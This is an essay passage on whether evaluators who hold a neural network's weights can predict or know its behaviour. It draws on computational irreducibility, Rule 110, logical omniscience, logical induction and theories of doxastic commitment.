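Another argument against prediction is that some systems may have no shortcut. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, compares an idealised planet, for which a formula gives the position at any later time, with systems that seem to have no such formula. He calls the second kind computationally irreducible. Predicting such a system means working out the consequences of its rules, which takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through, even if the rules are very simple and the predictor has complete information about the system.

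The six-weight network is reducible. Suppose again that each output becomes the next x1 and that the latest output is 0.5, but that the input from the world is now always 0.5. The outputs then alternate between 0 and 0.5, so we can tell that the output after a million more steps will be 0.5 without running those steps.

Three neurons are enough for something much less tractable. Take a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and update all of them at once with

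g(l, c, r) = ReLU(c + r) - ReLU(c + r - 1) - ReLU(l + c + r - 2),

where c is the cell's own value and l and r are those of its left and right neighbours. The new value is 1 if the cell or its right neighbour contains 1, unless all three cells do. This is Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest cellular automata (grids of cells that all follow one local rule). With a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, count it as irreducible for that reason, and knew of no other rule among the 256 with a proof.

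The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, expands chaotically for 1,103 steps and then settles down. Nobody knows how to find this out except by running the pattern. Bedau holds that the need for simulation is not a human weakness, because someone who could calculate at unlimited speed would finish sooner but "would still need to simulate".

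According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson and others object that a notion based on what one can derive can only be about knowledge, not about the world. The paper defends a metaphysical reading. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because a shortcut that nobody can find is useless even if it exists.

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball applies the idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks. Nobody designs a network's detailed workings. Training finds whatever works, as evolution does, and Ball regards the results of such processes as irreducible and almost always inscrutable. He expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but thinks they may never be perfectly predictable, and he warns against regulations that demand perfect explanations.

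The warning about regulation is sensible, but irreducibility is weak support for it. One can predict an irreducible system's behaviour on a given input perfectly by running a copy. The system lacks a prediction method that takes less computation than running it, which is different from lacking an explanation that a person can grasp. The fact that a network was trained also does not show that it has no shortcut, because training could in principle produce the six-weight network f. Ball quotes Wolfram's argument, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, that a system's computational power trades off against advance guarantees about it. But the quotation stops just before Wolfram introduces an "important loophole", which is that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility from which people can derive laws.

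*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) offers a better argument for irreducibility. If a learning system could get the same results with less computation, training would probably have led it to do so. The trained system should therefore have no easy simulation. This assumes that training is very good at eliminating unnecessary computation. A standard transformer, however, does about as much arithmetic to predict an obvious next word as a difficult one, so shortcuts may exist.

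There is some evidence that a language model's output can sometimes be predicted before the model finishes writing it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes, small programs that read a network's internal states. When a model writes an explanation before assigning a text to a category, the probes can often identify the category in advance, so the run can stop early. The probes are less confident about inputs that lead to longer outputs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes other probes that read a reasoning model's final answer well before it appears in the text.

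Speculative decoding, a widely used technique, also relies on predictions that take little compute. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which saves time if enough of the guesses are right (*Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, 2026). One team found that the benefit almost disappeared after about 20,000 tokens. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) points out that that team's small models had trained on much shorter texts, and finds no such decline for pairs of independently trained models. The large model still has to check every guess to make the output certain, but a prediction that only needs to be usually right often doesn't require a full run of the large model.

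### Predictable averages and exact guarantees

Physicists have long predicted approximate properties of large groups of molecules, such as the pressure of the air in a room, without predicting each molecule's path. *Prediction* (2010) notes that an office contains roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, and that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on the 256 simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value that discarded some detail, and looked for a rule that correctly updated the blocks. They succeeded for 240 of the 256. For example, Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, whose behaviour is simple. They could not tell whether they had failed on the other 16 for lack of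 computing power or because of a deeper obstacle.

Their result for Rule 110 is more useful to an evaluator than an average. They found that the sequence 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. One can check this by hand, because five neighbouring cells depend on only seven cells at the previous step, and none of the 128 possible values of those seven produces 01010. This proves the claim for rows of any length and at every later step, even though Rule 110 can carry out any computation. So even if there is no quick way to predict in detail what a system will do, there may be a quick proof that it will never do some particular thing.

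This is why irreducibility is only indirectly relevant to safety. It concerns the computation needed to predict one run, which is usually within an evaluator's means. Repeating that computation for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts is infeasible, but a proof that covers all of them makes the repetition unnecessary, whether or not each run has a shortcut. Worden's own engineering example is a steam locomotive, which is complicated but stays on its rails, so its safety case need not cover streets, fields and beaches. He denies that large networks have comparable properties that anyone could prove. Irreducibility alone doesn't show that he is right, and Rule 110 is a counterexample to the general inference from irreducibility to a lack of provable properties.

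The predictable properties, however, may not be the ones that matter. Wolfram raises this problem for machine learning, where training curves can be smooth but reveal little about how a network processes information. Averages can also leave out rare events that matter. One molecule with an unusual path makes no difference to the pressure of a gas, but a single answer that helps someone build a weapon could matter more than a million harmless ones. Bedau notes that by watching many random starting patterns in the Game of Life, one can measure how often they quickly produce a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid. That frequency is a law about random patterns, and it needn't hold when someone chooses the pattern, as people who try to misuse a chatbot choose their prompts.

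### Running a copy first

Bedau accepts simulation as prediction in principle, because if we have the rules and all the relevant outside conditions, we can derive with complete certainty what the system will do. This seems right for a given input. A company that wants to know how its model will answer 500 fixed questions can put them to a copy. If the company holds constant everything in the corrected premise 1, including the order of operations and the seed, the deployed model will give the same answers. The company then knows the answers before any customer does, even if it has no idea why the model gives them.

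To predict behaviour by running a copy of the network, the evaluator needs the whole input in advance. For an agent, this includes what websites, users and other agents will send back, so the evaluator must reproduce the agent's surroundings too. If a web page changes between the trial and the real run, the agent's behaviour may differ from the copy's from that step onward. An operator could instead wait for each real input, run the copy on it and inspect the result before letting the agent act. This method works only once the system is in use, so it cannot support a decision made before release.

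Running a network also establishes nothing directly about inputs that nobody has tried. Someone could make a million correct predictions about f, all for inputs with the larger number first, without discovering that its last weight had changed from 1 to 3.

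## Why knowing the weights is not knowing everything that follows

Test runs can miss a changed weight in f, but an evaluator who has the new list of weights can work out the effect of the change. Premise 3 generalises from such cases to the claim that anyone who knows some facts can know what they entail. If that is true, an evaluator who knows the weights can find every fault of the ideal function.

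Someone can know a network's weights without knowing everything that follows from them. The opposite view seems more plausible than it is, partly because the standard formal theory of knowledge implies a stronger claim, that whoever knows some facts already knows everything they entail. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

The theory goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but has no information about the dog. The four possible worlds are hen and dog, hen alone, dog alone, and neither. The clucking rules out the two without a hen. Zoe knows that the hen is in the yard because it is there in both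 remaining worlds. She doesn't know whether the dog is there, because it is there in only one of them.

Write Kp for "the agent knows p". Kp is true if p is true in every world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Two principles follow from this definition:

- **Axiom K (distribution):** if the agent knows that p implies q, and knows p, then the agent knows q. Both p and "p implies q" are true in every world the agent has not ruled out, so q is true there too.
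- **Necessitation:** the agent knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all worlds.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who models knowledge in this way has to accept axiom K, whatever they assume about which worlds an agent can tell apart. Logical omniscience then takes three steps:

1. Suppose that p entails q. Then "p implies q" is a logical truth.
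2. By necessitation, the agent knows that p implies q.
3. By axiom K, if the agent knows p, the agent knows q.

Let p be the six weights and the architecture of f, together with the rules of arithmetic, and let q be the bound of 1. An agent of Hintikka's kind who knows p also knows q, without doing the two lines of algebra. Now let p describe the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, and let q be an exact statement of any fault the model has, for example that some prompt of under 1,000 tokens makes a particular string of tokens the most probable answer. The agent knows this q too, because every possible world with those weights also has that fault. The same three steps prove it, since they don't depend on how long p is or how hard it is to derive q from p.

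An agent that knew everything that follows from the weights would still not know facts the weights don't determine, such as what a web page will contain next week. But it would not need to test the ideal network itself.

No evaluator knows everything that follows from the facts they know. Aaronson observes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He quotes Alan Turing on the mistake of assuming that when someone learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that if people were logically omniscient, nobody could learn anything by thinking about facts they already knew.

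An idealisation can be false and still useful, as frictionless surfaces are in physics. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, accepts that it is often harmless to assume that someone knows everything that follows from what they know, but gives cases where it is not. In computer security, for example, an eavesdropper who knew every consequence of a large number's digits would know its prime factors, and so could break codes that depend on factoring being hard. The assumption is not harmless in evaluating a neural network either, because it treats the evaluator as already knowing what they have to work out from the weights.

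### Certainty about every output

Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief does not help. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, including the law that if A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 entails it, because every statement entails a mathematical truth, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet.

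Let W be a statement of a network's weights and architecture, and let O be a true statement of which token gets the highest score for some prompt in exact arithmetic. W entails O, so a reasoner who is certain of W must be certain of O. The same holds for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Someone who suspects that the file is corrupt and gives W a probability of 0.9 must still give O at least 0.9. If W also includes the number format and the order of operations, a reasoner who is certain of W must also be certain of the scores that a real server computes.

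An ideal Bayesian is a reasoner whose beliefs are coherent and who updates them by Bayes' theorem. If a hidden trigger is an exactly defined property of the function, an ideal Bayesian who had the weights could not say there was a 5% chance that the model had one. The probability would have to be 0 or 1, but real risk assessments need numbers in between. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which only observation can reduce, from logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce. An evaluator who doesn't know what users will type is empirically uncertain. One who has the prompt and the weights but has not yet run the network is logically uncertain, and standard probability theory cannot represent that state.

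The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent person will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an evaluator has f's six weights but has not done the algebra, and thinks it 30% likely that f exceeds 1 for some inputs between 0 and 1. The evaluator should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. A bookmaker who has done the algebra and knows that f never exceeds 1 on those inputs can sell the ticket and be sure of keeping the 30 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling this standard implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other person lacks. The evaluator's 30% may just reflect a lack of time, and only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe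 from all such bookmakers.

I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, Hacking's approach requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A entails B. The 30% is therefore acceptable until the evaluator finds the proof, when it must drop to zero. But the approach does not determine what the number should be before then, and an evaluator may have to decide about a release while no proof exists.

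### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a standard for beliefs about sentences that have not yet been proved. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.6 means that the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 60 cents. Over successive days, a theorem prover outputs more proved sentences. Traders are programs that respond to each day's prices. They must compute their trades for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

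A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings and losses are possible on a given day if they follow from some assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the theorem prover has published by then. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. The paper gives an algorithm for constructing one. The algorithm combines all the traders into a single trader, with a budget for each and smaller stakes for those later in the list. Each day it then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

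This condition forces prices to converge, because otherwise a trader could forever buy when a price was low and sell when it was high. In the limit, the prices are coherent. The condition also ensures that the inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually gives each late digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. If a program's outputs always stay within some range, it learns this "in a timely manner", often long before anyone could check the outputs one by one. The bound on f is a claim of this kind, as are many claims that evaluators would like to make about larger systems.

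These guarantees concern the long run, but an evaluator has one network and a deadline. Because the condition rules out only unlimited profit, a market could set foolish prices for the first billion days and sensible ones afterwards and still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence, a day by which its price will have come within a chosen distance of 1. With such a rule, one could determine whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was still too low after the deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, which is impossible because no algorithm can decide provability in general. A claim about finitely many prompts does have such a deadline, but for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts it is too far off to be useful.

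"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm was not designed to be fast, its running time depends on details such as the order in which it lists the traders, and it cannot choose which questions to spend more computation on. The paper does make a good case that someone can reasonably be 60% confident about a mathematical property of a fixed network, but it gives an evaluator no way to tell today whether 60% is the right number for a particular network.

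### Beliefs that stop short of their consequences

Other responses change the definition of belief or knowledge. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes what an agent explicitly believes from what it implicitly believes, which includes everything that follows from its explicit beliefs. An evaluator who has read f's weights but not done the algebra explicitly believes what the weights are but only implicitly believes the bound.

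This is a convenient way to state the modest version of the claim, since every exactly stated property of a network is implicit in its weights. But it attributes the same implicit beliefs to someone who has studied Kimi K3 for a year as to someone who downloaded it this morning and trusts the file. (Whether people are nevertheless answerable for consequences they have not noticed, as Isaac Levi and Robert Brandom argue in different ways and Gilbert Harman's work gives reason to doubt, is the subject of the next section.)

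Levesque's logic of explicit belief also gives an odd explanation of why people miss consequences of what they believe. It replaces possible worlds with situations in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Somebody can then believe p and "not p or q" without believing q, because in some situations p is both true and false. But an evaluator who has missed the bound on f does not suspect that a weight both is and isn't 1. Explicit belief still obeys a weaker logic, so anyone who believes p also believes "p or r" for every r, even if r is about something they have never heard of.

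Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern addressed that last problem in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* by requiring an agent to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. In Halpern and Pucella's version, an agent knows p only if p is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible and p is on a list of sentences the agent is aware of. This describes one weakness in evaluations well, because evaluators don't check for kinds of harm that no one has thought of.

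The awareness model poorly describes an evaluator who asks whether f ever exceeds 1 and can't tell. Parikh (2007) makes this objection in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians were well aware of the conjecture when he wrote, but nobody knew whether it was true. If "aware" were stretched to mean "has worked out", the list of sentences the agent is aware of would only record what the agent knows and would explain nothing. The model also leaves the laws of probability unchanged, so the bound on f would still have probability 1 and the model couldn't represent the evaluator's 30% doubt.

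Impossible worlds fit this doubt better. Halpern and Pucella describe Alice, who does not know whether a number is prime. It seems natural that she considers two worlds possible, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, although one of them is logically impossible. Similarly, an evaluator might consider one world where f stays within its bound and another where the same six weights produce 1.2, and give the second a probability of 0.3.

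This approach excludes too little. Halpern and Pucella prove that if the agent may consider only impossible worlds, the sentences it knows can be any collection, and the only general constraint on the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. The model can therefore represent any evaluator's state of mind, but it does not specify which impossible worlds a week of analysis would eliminate. Halpern and Pucella remark that the question of how to generate suitable impossible worlds has received little attention.

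### Separate compartments and the use of deduction

Stalnaker keeps ordinary possible worlds but holds that a person has several belief states for different purposes, rather than one unified state. Each state contains all its own consequences, but people often fail to combine them. An evaluator might use the six weights when running the network, and the fact that inputs lie between 0 and 1 when reading the contract with the customer, but miss the bound because it follows only from both together.

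Large organisations do fail in this way, when one team knows the model and another knows the system prompt. But an evaluator can write the weights and the range of inputs on the same sheet of paper and still not work out the bound that follows from them. If both facts are in one compartment of the evaluator's beliefs, Stalnaker's account implies that the evaluator already knows the bound. To avoid this, his defender has to divide the evaluator's beliefs more and more finely, until the compartments are just a record of what the evaluator has and has not worked out.

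Whether somebody "can know" a consequence of what they already know may depend on how the question is asked. Aaronson repeats Stalnaker's example of the number 1591. Most people could soon confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but they would probably be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the correct answers to the two questions have the same content. Someone who has the weights of a language model is in a similar position. They can check whether a given prompt leads to a given answer by running the model once, but finding a prompt that leads to that answer may take an enormous search, even if they could confirm the right prompt in seconds.

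Parikh begins by asking what deduction changes, using an example from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square of side 2. The boy first answers 4, which would give an area of 16 instead of 8, and then 3, which gives 9. He finally agrees that the answer is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates concludes that the boy already had the knowledge in him. Parikh sees a tension in this, since Socrates had to lead the boy through the deduction before he reached his new state of mind.

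Parikh proposes that choices reveal beliefs, including choices about which sentences to agree with. He calls a belief state incomplete if the person accepts some sentences but does not accept a consequence of them, and incoherent if the person denies that consequence. Incoherence is common even in tiny problems. He cites the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, and 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

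A hurried evaluator could make a similar mistake about the six-weight network. Each neuron can output as much as 1, and the final step adds the two outputs, so the evaluator might say that f can reach 2. This evaluator's beliefs are incoherent, because the weights imply that f never exceeds 1. A colleague with no opinion about the maximum has beliefs that are merely incomplete. After doing the algebra, both might approve a use of f that they had refused before because it requires outputs of at most 1. They have learned something by deduction, in the clear sense that their choices have changed although the weights have not.

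Parikh acknowledges that choices are an imperfect guide to belief, because they also depend on preferences. An evaluator who thought a system was safe might still refuse to approve it for fear of being blamed if it failed. Parikh's account also describes a person's state before and after a deduction, and is not meant to measure how much work the deduction takes.

### Knowing as being able to answer

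Aaronson makes that work part of the definition of knowing. He suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having an internal method that answers a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. His criterion for known primes in the previous section applies the same idea. People have a fast method for questions like multiplying 43 by 37, but not for questions like factoring 1591.

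Such know-how can include everything that follows from it and still be limited. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham listed some simple, efficiently computable functions and rules for building new ones, such as applying one function to the result of another. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. A person can therefore know every method that follows from Cobham's rules and still lack a fast method for many problems.

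Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal, and they matter for networks too:

- **Learning:** if an agent already "knows" every efficient method, it is unclear how the agent could learn a new one. Aaronson replies that people may not realise that they have a method, or that it solves the problem in front of them.
- **The choice of family:** "Is 432,150 composite?" is easy for someone who notices the final 0, but hard for someone who treats it as an arbitrary large number. Similarly, the bound on f is easy for someone who notices that the two neurons have opposite weights.
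- **Fixed size:** complexity theory describes how effort grows with the size of a problem. Perfect chess on the ordinary board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and so counts as efficient. Kimi K3 is also a single object of fixed size. Aaronson answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice.

Parikh extends this point by noting that any single true statement has a short proof in some sound formal system. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, a sound system can include it as an axiom and prove it in one line, but nobody would have grounds to trust that axiom. Similarly, an evaluator who assumed that a model was safe could prove its safety in one line, but would have no grounds for the assumption. The example suggests that knowing requires a good reason to rely on the method as well as a fast method.

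The logicians Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets propose a complexity test for theories of knowledge. A theory passes if, whenever it implies that an agent knows a statement, the statement has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the knowledge claim. In the logics they favour, the claim includes a reason, so a claim that depends on a long derivation must be correspondingly long. Under such a logic, an evaluator who claimed to know that a network was safe would have to include a justification in the claim. But the test only limits how fast proofs grow with the length of the claim, so a proof within that limit may still be too long for a particular evaluator to find or check.

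Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. Evaluators may need only a less ambitious idea that Halpern and Pucella review, called algorithmic knowledge. An agent has a specified procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?", and knows whatever the procedure returns "yes" for. If the procedure is sound, a "yes" is always correct. Evaluators often use specified software, so the fair objection that people seldom follow one fixed procedure applies less to them. When the software cannot settle a question, "?" is an accurate result.

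We also need a practical standard like this to make sense of "knowing the weights". Reading the weights of Kimi K3 aloud at one per second would take almost 90,000 years, so nobody knows them from memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes knowing that somebody murdered Dave from knowing who did. Similarly, a person can know that a file contains a model's weights without knowing what the weights are. We can still say that an evaluator with the file knows each weight, because looking one up takes a moment. But if this counts as knowledge because the evaluator can get the answer quickly, an evaluator with no usable way to derive a consequence of the weights does not yet know that consequence.

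### The readings of premise 3 that survive

If "can know" means only that the facts settle the answer, premise 3 is true but adds nothing to the modest version of the claim. It is also true of a reasoner with unlimited time, memory and skill, at least for exact questions about a finite set of inputs. As a statement about what actual evaluators can find out, it is false if it covers every consequence: the rules of chess entail the best first move, but knowing them does not put that move within anyone's reach. A narrower version is defensible:

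3. Whoever knows some facts can know a consequence of those facts if they have a method that can derive it with the time and memory available, and good reason to trust the result.

The algebra establishes the bound on f, and a forward pass computes Kimi K3's scores on one prompt, given suitable hardware and software. A claim about everything the model might do with any prompt needs some other method, and having the weights file does not guarantee that one exists.

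## Believing something and being committed to its consequences

Suppose the hurried evaluator who thinks f can reach 2 on inputs between 0 and 1 has also signed a statement of f's weights. A colleague could fairly reply that the statement already rules out a value of 2 on those inputs, even though the evaluator has not done the algebra. People can therefore be answerable for consequences they neither know nor believe. Philosophers call this being committed to those consequences.

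### Commitment, performance and entitlement

The American philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished a person's doxastic commitments (what they are committed to believing) from their performance (what they believe). Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, gives the example of someone who believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg and learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, but she may not have put the two facts together. When she does, her performance improves but her commitments stay the same. Levi compares such a commitment to a promise, with some differences. People may fail to keep it because they can't do the calculation, or because they are upset or distracted.

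On this view, an agent who believes everything that follows from their beliefs represents what we are committed to believing, though no real person believes all of it. Levi's theory of how people should change their minds covers only such ideal states, much as classical thermodynamics covers systems in equilibrium, and leaves open how anyone reaches one. Olsson objects that a theory of commitments would be empty unless taking on a commitment made a person at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. The objection has some force for large networks, since someone who accepts a list of 2.8 trillion weights takes on a vast number of commitments and can fulfil very few of them.

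Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, starts from conversation instead of private belief. Skovgaard-Olsen (2015), in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments*, explains Brandom's account as a kind of scorekeeping. Whoever asserts something becomes obliged to defend it against appropriate challenges, and listeners keep track of these obligations. A speaker's acknowledged commitments are the claims they are prepared to affirm, and their consequential commitments are the claims that follow from those, whether or not the speaker has noticed. If someone says that Berlin is north of the village of Behrendorf and that Copenhagen is south of it, a listener can object that Berlin would then be north of Copenhagen, which is false.

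Brandom adds a third status, entitlement. A speaker is entitled to a claim if they can answer challenges to it, or if it is the kind of claim that needs no defence until somebody gives a reason to doubt it. Other people may then rely on the claim and refer anyone who questions it to the original speaker. A person can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when they state a guess as fact.

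### Frege's axioms and Russell's letter

The German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms. One of them implied, roughly, that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself. The set of all such sets leads to a contradiction. If it is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

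Frege had not believed this contradiction and would have rejected it if anyone had put it to him, but he was committed to it because his axioms entailed it. Skovgaard-Olsen quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that Frege was not irrational to believe his axioms, and would have been irrational only if he had stuck to them after Russell's discovery. Frege saw the problem immediately. We can therefore judge a person separately from their claims. Frege had reasoned responsibly, even though nobody could safely build on his system as it stood.

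The example also raises a difficulty for the idea of commitment. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so Frege was apparently committed to 1 + 1 = 3 as well. Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, generalises the problem. Suppose that Ada accepts the axioms of arithmetic but believes, on the word of an unreliable source, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms entail the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent and she is committed to every statement. Most people have some hidden inconsistency in their beliefs. If that commits them all to everything, knowing a person's commitments is useless.

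Brandom's account avoids this by treating inconsistent claims like promises to be in two places at once. Someone who makes both promises has taken on obligations they cannot both meet, but they have not promised to do everything. Similarly, listeners should stop treating someone whose claims clash as entitled to those claims. Williams suggests instead that commitments follow only from beliefs that a person combines. He imagines two people who both believe that a patio is square, that one side is 8 metres long and another 7, and that its area is 49 square metres. One buys 28 metres of fencing and the other buys 30. The first has combined the square shape with the 7-metre side, and the second has combined the two lengths. To explain what each person bought, we need to know which beliefs they combined, so Williams thinks this extra structure is justified on independent grounds.

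A list of weights cannot be inconsistent in this way, because any list of numbers defines some function for a given architecture. Contradictions can arise when someone adds claims about what that function does.

### Harman's objections to a direct rule

The traditional view is that logic tells people how to think. Frege held that its laws "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*). The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that logic has no such direct connection to how people should think. Steinberger, in *Consequence and Normative Guidance*, credits him with pointing out that working out a logic and working out a theory of reasoning are separate tasks. Skovgaard-Olsen uses the philosopher Hartry Field's summary of Harman's case, which divides it into four problems.

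Noticing a consequence of one's beliefs may be a reason to give up one of them. Williams illustrates this with a detective story that goes roughly as follows. Beth believes that the murderer is one of the staff and was in the shed at midnight, that the person in the shed was over six feet tall, and that only the butler among the staff is that tall. When Ada points out that these beliefs imply the butler did it, Beth may accept the conclusion or decide that she was wrong about who was in the shed.

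The next problem Harman raises is clutter. The weights of f entail that f(0.7, 0.2) is less than 1, less than 2, less than 3 and so on, and nobody should fill their mind with such facts. People may also reasonably keep beliefs they know to be inconsistent when they can't see how to fix them. Harman thinks most of us are in this position with the liar paradox (the puzzle of the sentence "this sentence is false"), and that we should avoid drawing conclusions from the inconsistency.

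Finally, nobody can recognise all the consequences of their beliefs, so it would be absurd to demand that they believe them all. Nobody can recognise every inconsistency either. Field's example is the belief that no continuous function can map a line segment onto a whole square. Any rational person would have believed this until Giuseppe Peano proved it false, although it was already inconsistent with accepted mathematics.

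John MacFarlane responded by asking what a rule connecting logic with belief would have to look like. He calls such rules bridge principles. They have the form "if A and B entail C, then ...", followed by a statement about what one ought to believe, may believe or has reason to believe. He gets 36 candidates by varying four things:

- whether the rule gives an obligation, a permission or a reason that other reasons can outweigh;
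- whether it concerns believing C or merely not disbelieving it;
- whether the "ought" applies to the belief in C alone, to the beliefs in A, B and C separately, or to the whole combination;
- whether the rule applies to every entailment or only to those the person knows about.

The simplest version is that anyone who believes A and B ought to believe C, and Harman's objections all count against it. A more cautious version is that people ought not to believe A and B while disbelieving C. Beth can follow this rule by changing her mind about the shed, and nobody has to form a belief about every number greater than f(0.7, 0.2). But people still break the cautious rule if they disbelieve a consequence they had no way of recognising.

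Restricting the rule to known entailments would solve that problem, but MacFarlane points out that the less logic people knew, the freer they would be to believe what they like. People look for consequences partly to find out what they already ought to believe. The objection matters for AI evaluation because holding developers only to the consequences they knew about would reward them for not looking for others.

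### Challenges that a speaker has to accept

Skovgaard-Olsen proposes that logic governs what speakers must answer for in an argument and need not directly govern their private beliefs. If a speaker's claims entail C and somebody uses C to challenge them, the speaker must either defend C or withdraw one of the claims. Listeners may hold the speaker to C, but they have no duty to search for every consequence of those claims.

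This deals well with most of Harman's problems. The speaker can still choose which claim to give up, nobody is likely to raise a challenge based on a pointless consequence, and nobody has to find all the consequences in advance. A speaker does seem to face few challenges if the audience knows little logic, but Skovgaard-Olsen replies that the obligation never expires. Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893 and still had to answer Russell nine years later.

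Skovgaard-Olsen also follows Levi in treating complete consistency as an ideal that we can't reach, but that we acknowledge whenever we try to get closer to it through education or with tools such as computers. Other people help too. In the Wason selection task, people have to decide which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Skovgaard-Olsen cites research in which about 10% usually succeeded alone, compared with about 70% when groups discussed the problem. Some groups worked out the answer together, without any one member having found it first.

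### One hundred claims at 99% each

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, inconsistency seems right rather than merely excusable. An author has good evidence for every claim in a book, but knows from experience that books contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. The author believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false.

Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author would be right to stand by any single claim and also to think the book probably contains an error. With 1,000 claims, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.004%. If the 100 claims instead all depended on one source, so that they were either all true or all false, the probability would remain 99%.

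Skovgaard-Olsen proposes that readers keep two scores, one for the claims in the chapters, which the author undertakes to defend, and one for the preface, where the author assesses the book as an outside scorekeeper would. The inconsistency affects only the second score, so readers can still use the chapters. This is a sensible account of who has to defend what, but it doesn't show how much to trust a conclusion that needs all 100 claims to be true. The 37% is a better guide to that.

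The same arithmetic applies to an evaluation report. If it contains 100 independent findings and each is 99% reliable, at least one is probably wrong. Each finding would have to be about 99.99% reliable for there to be a 99% chance that all of them are correct.

Deriving a property from the weights can avoid much of this problem. The derivation has a single premise, the statement of the weights, and the derived property is at least as probable as that premise. An evaluator can become almost certain of the premise by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file, which in practice change whenever the file does). But a claim about a deployed system also needs premises about the server's arithmetic, the system prompt and the range of inputs, and the doubts about these accumulate as they do in the book.

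### What a developer takes on by certifying the weights

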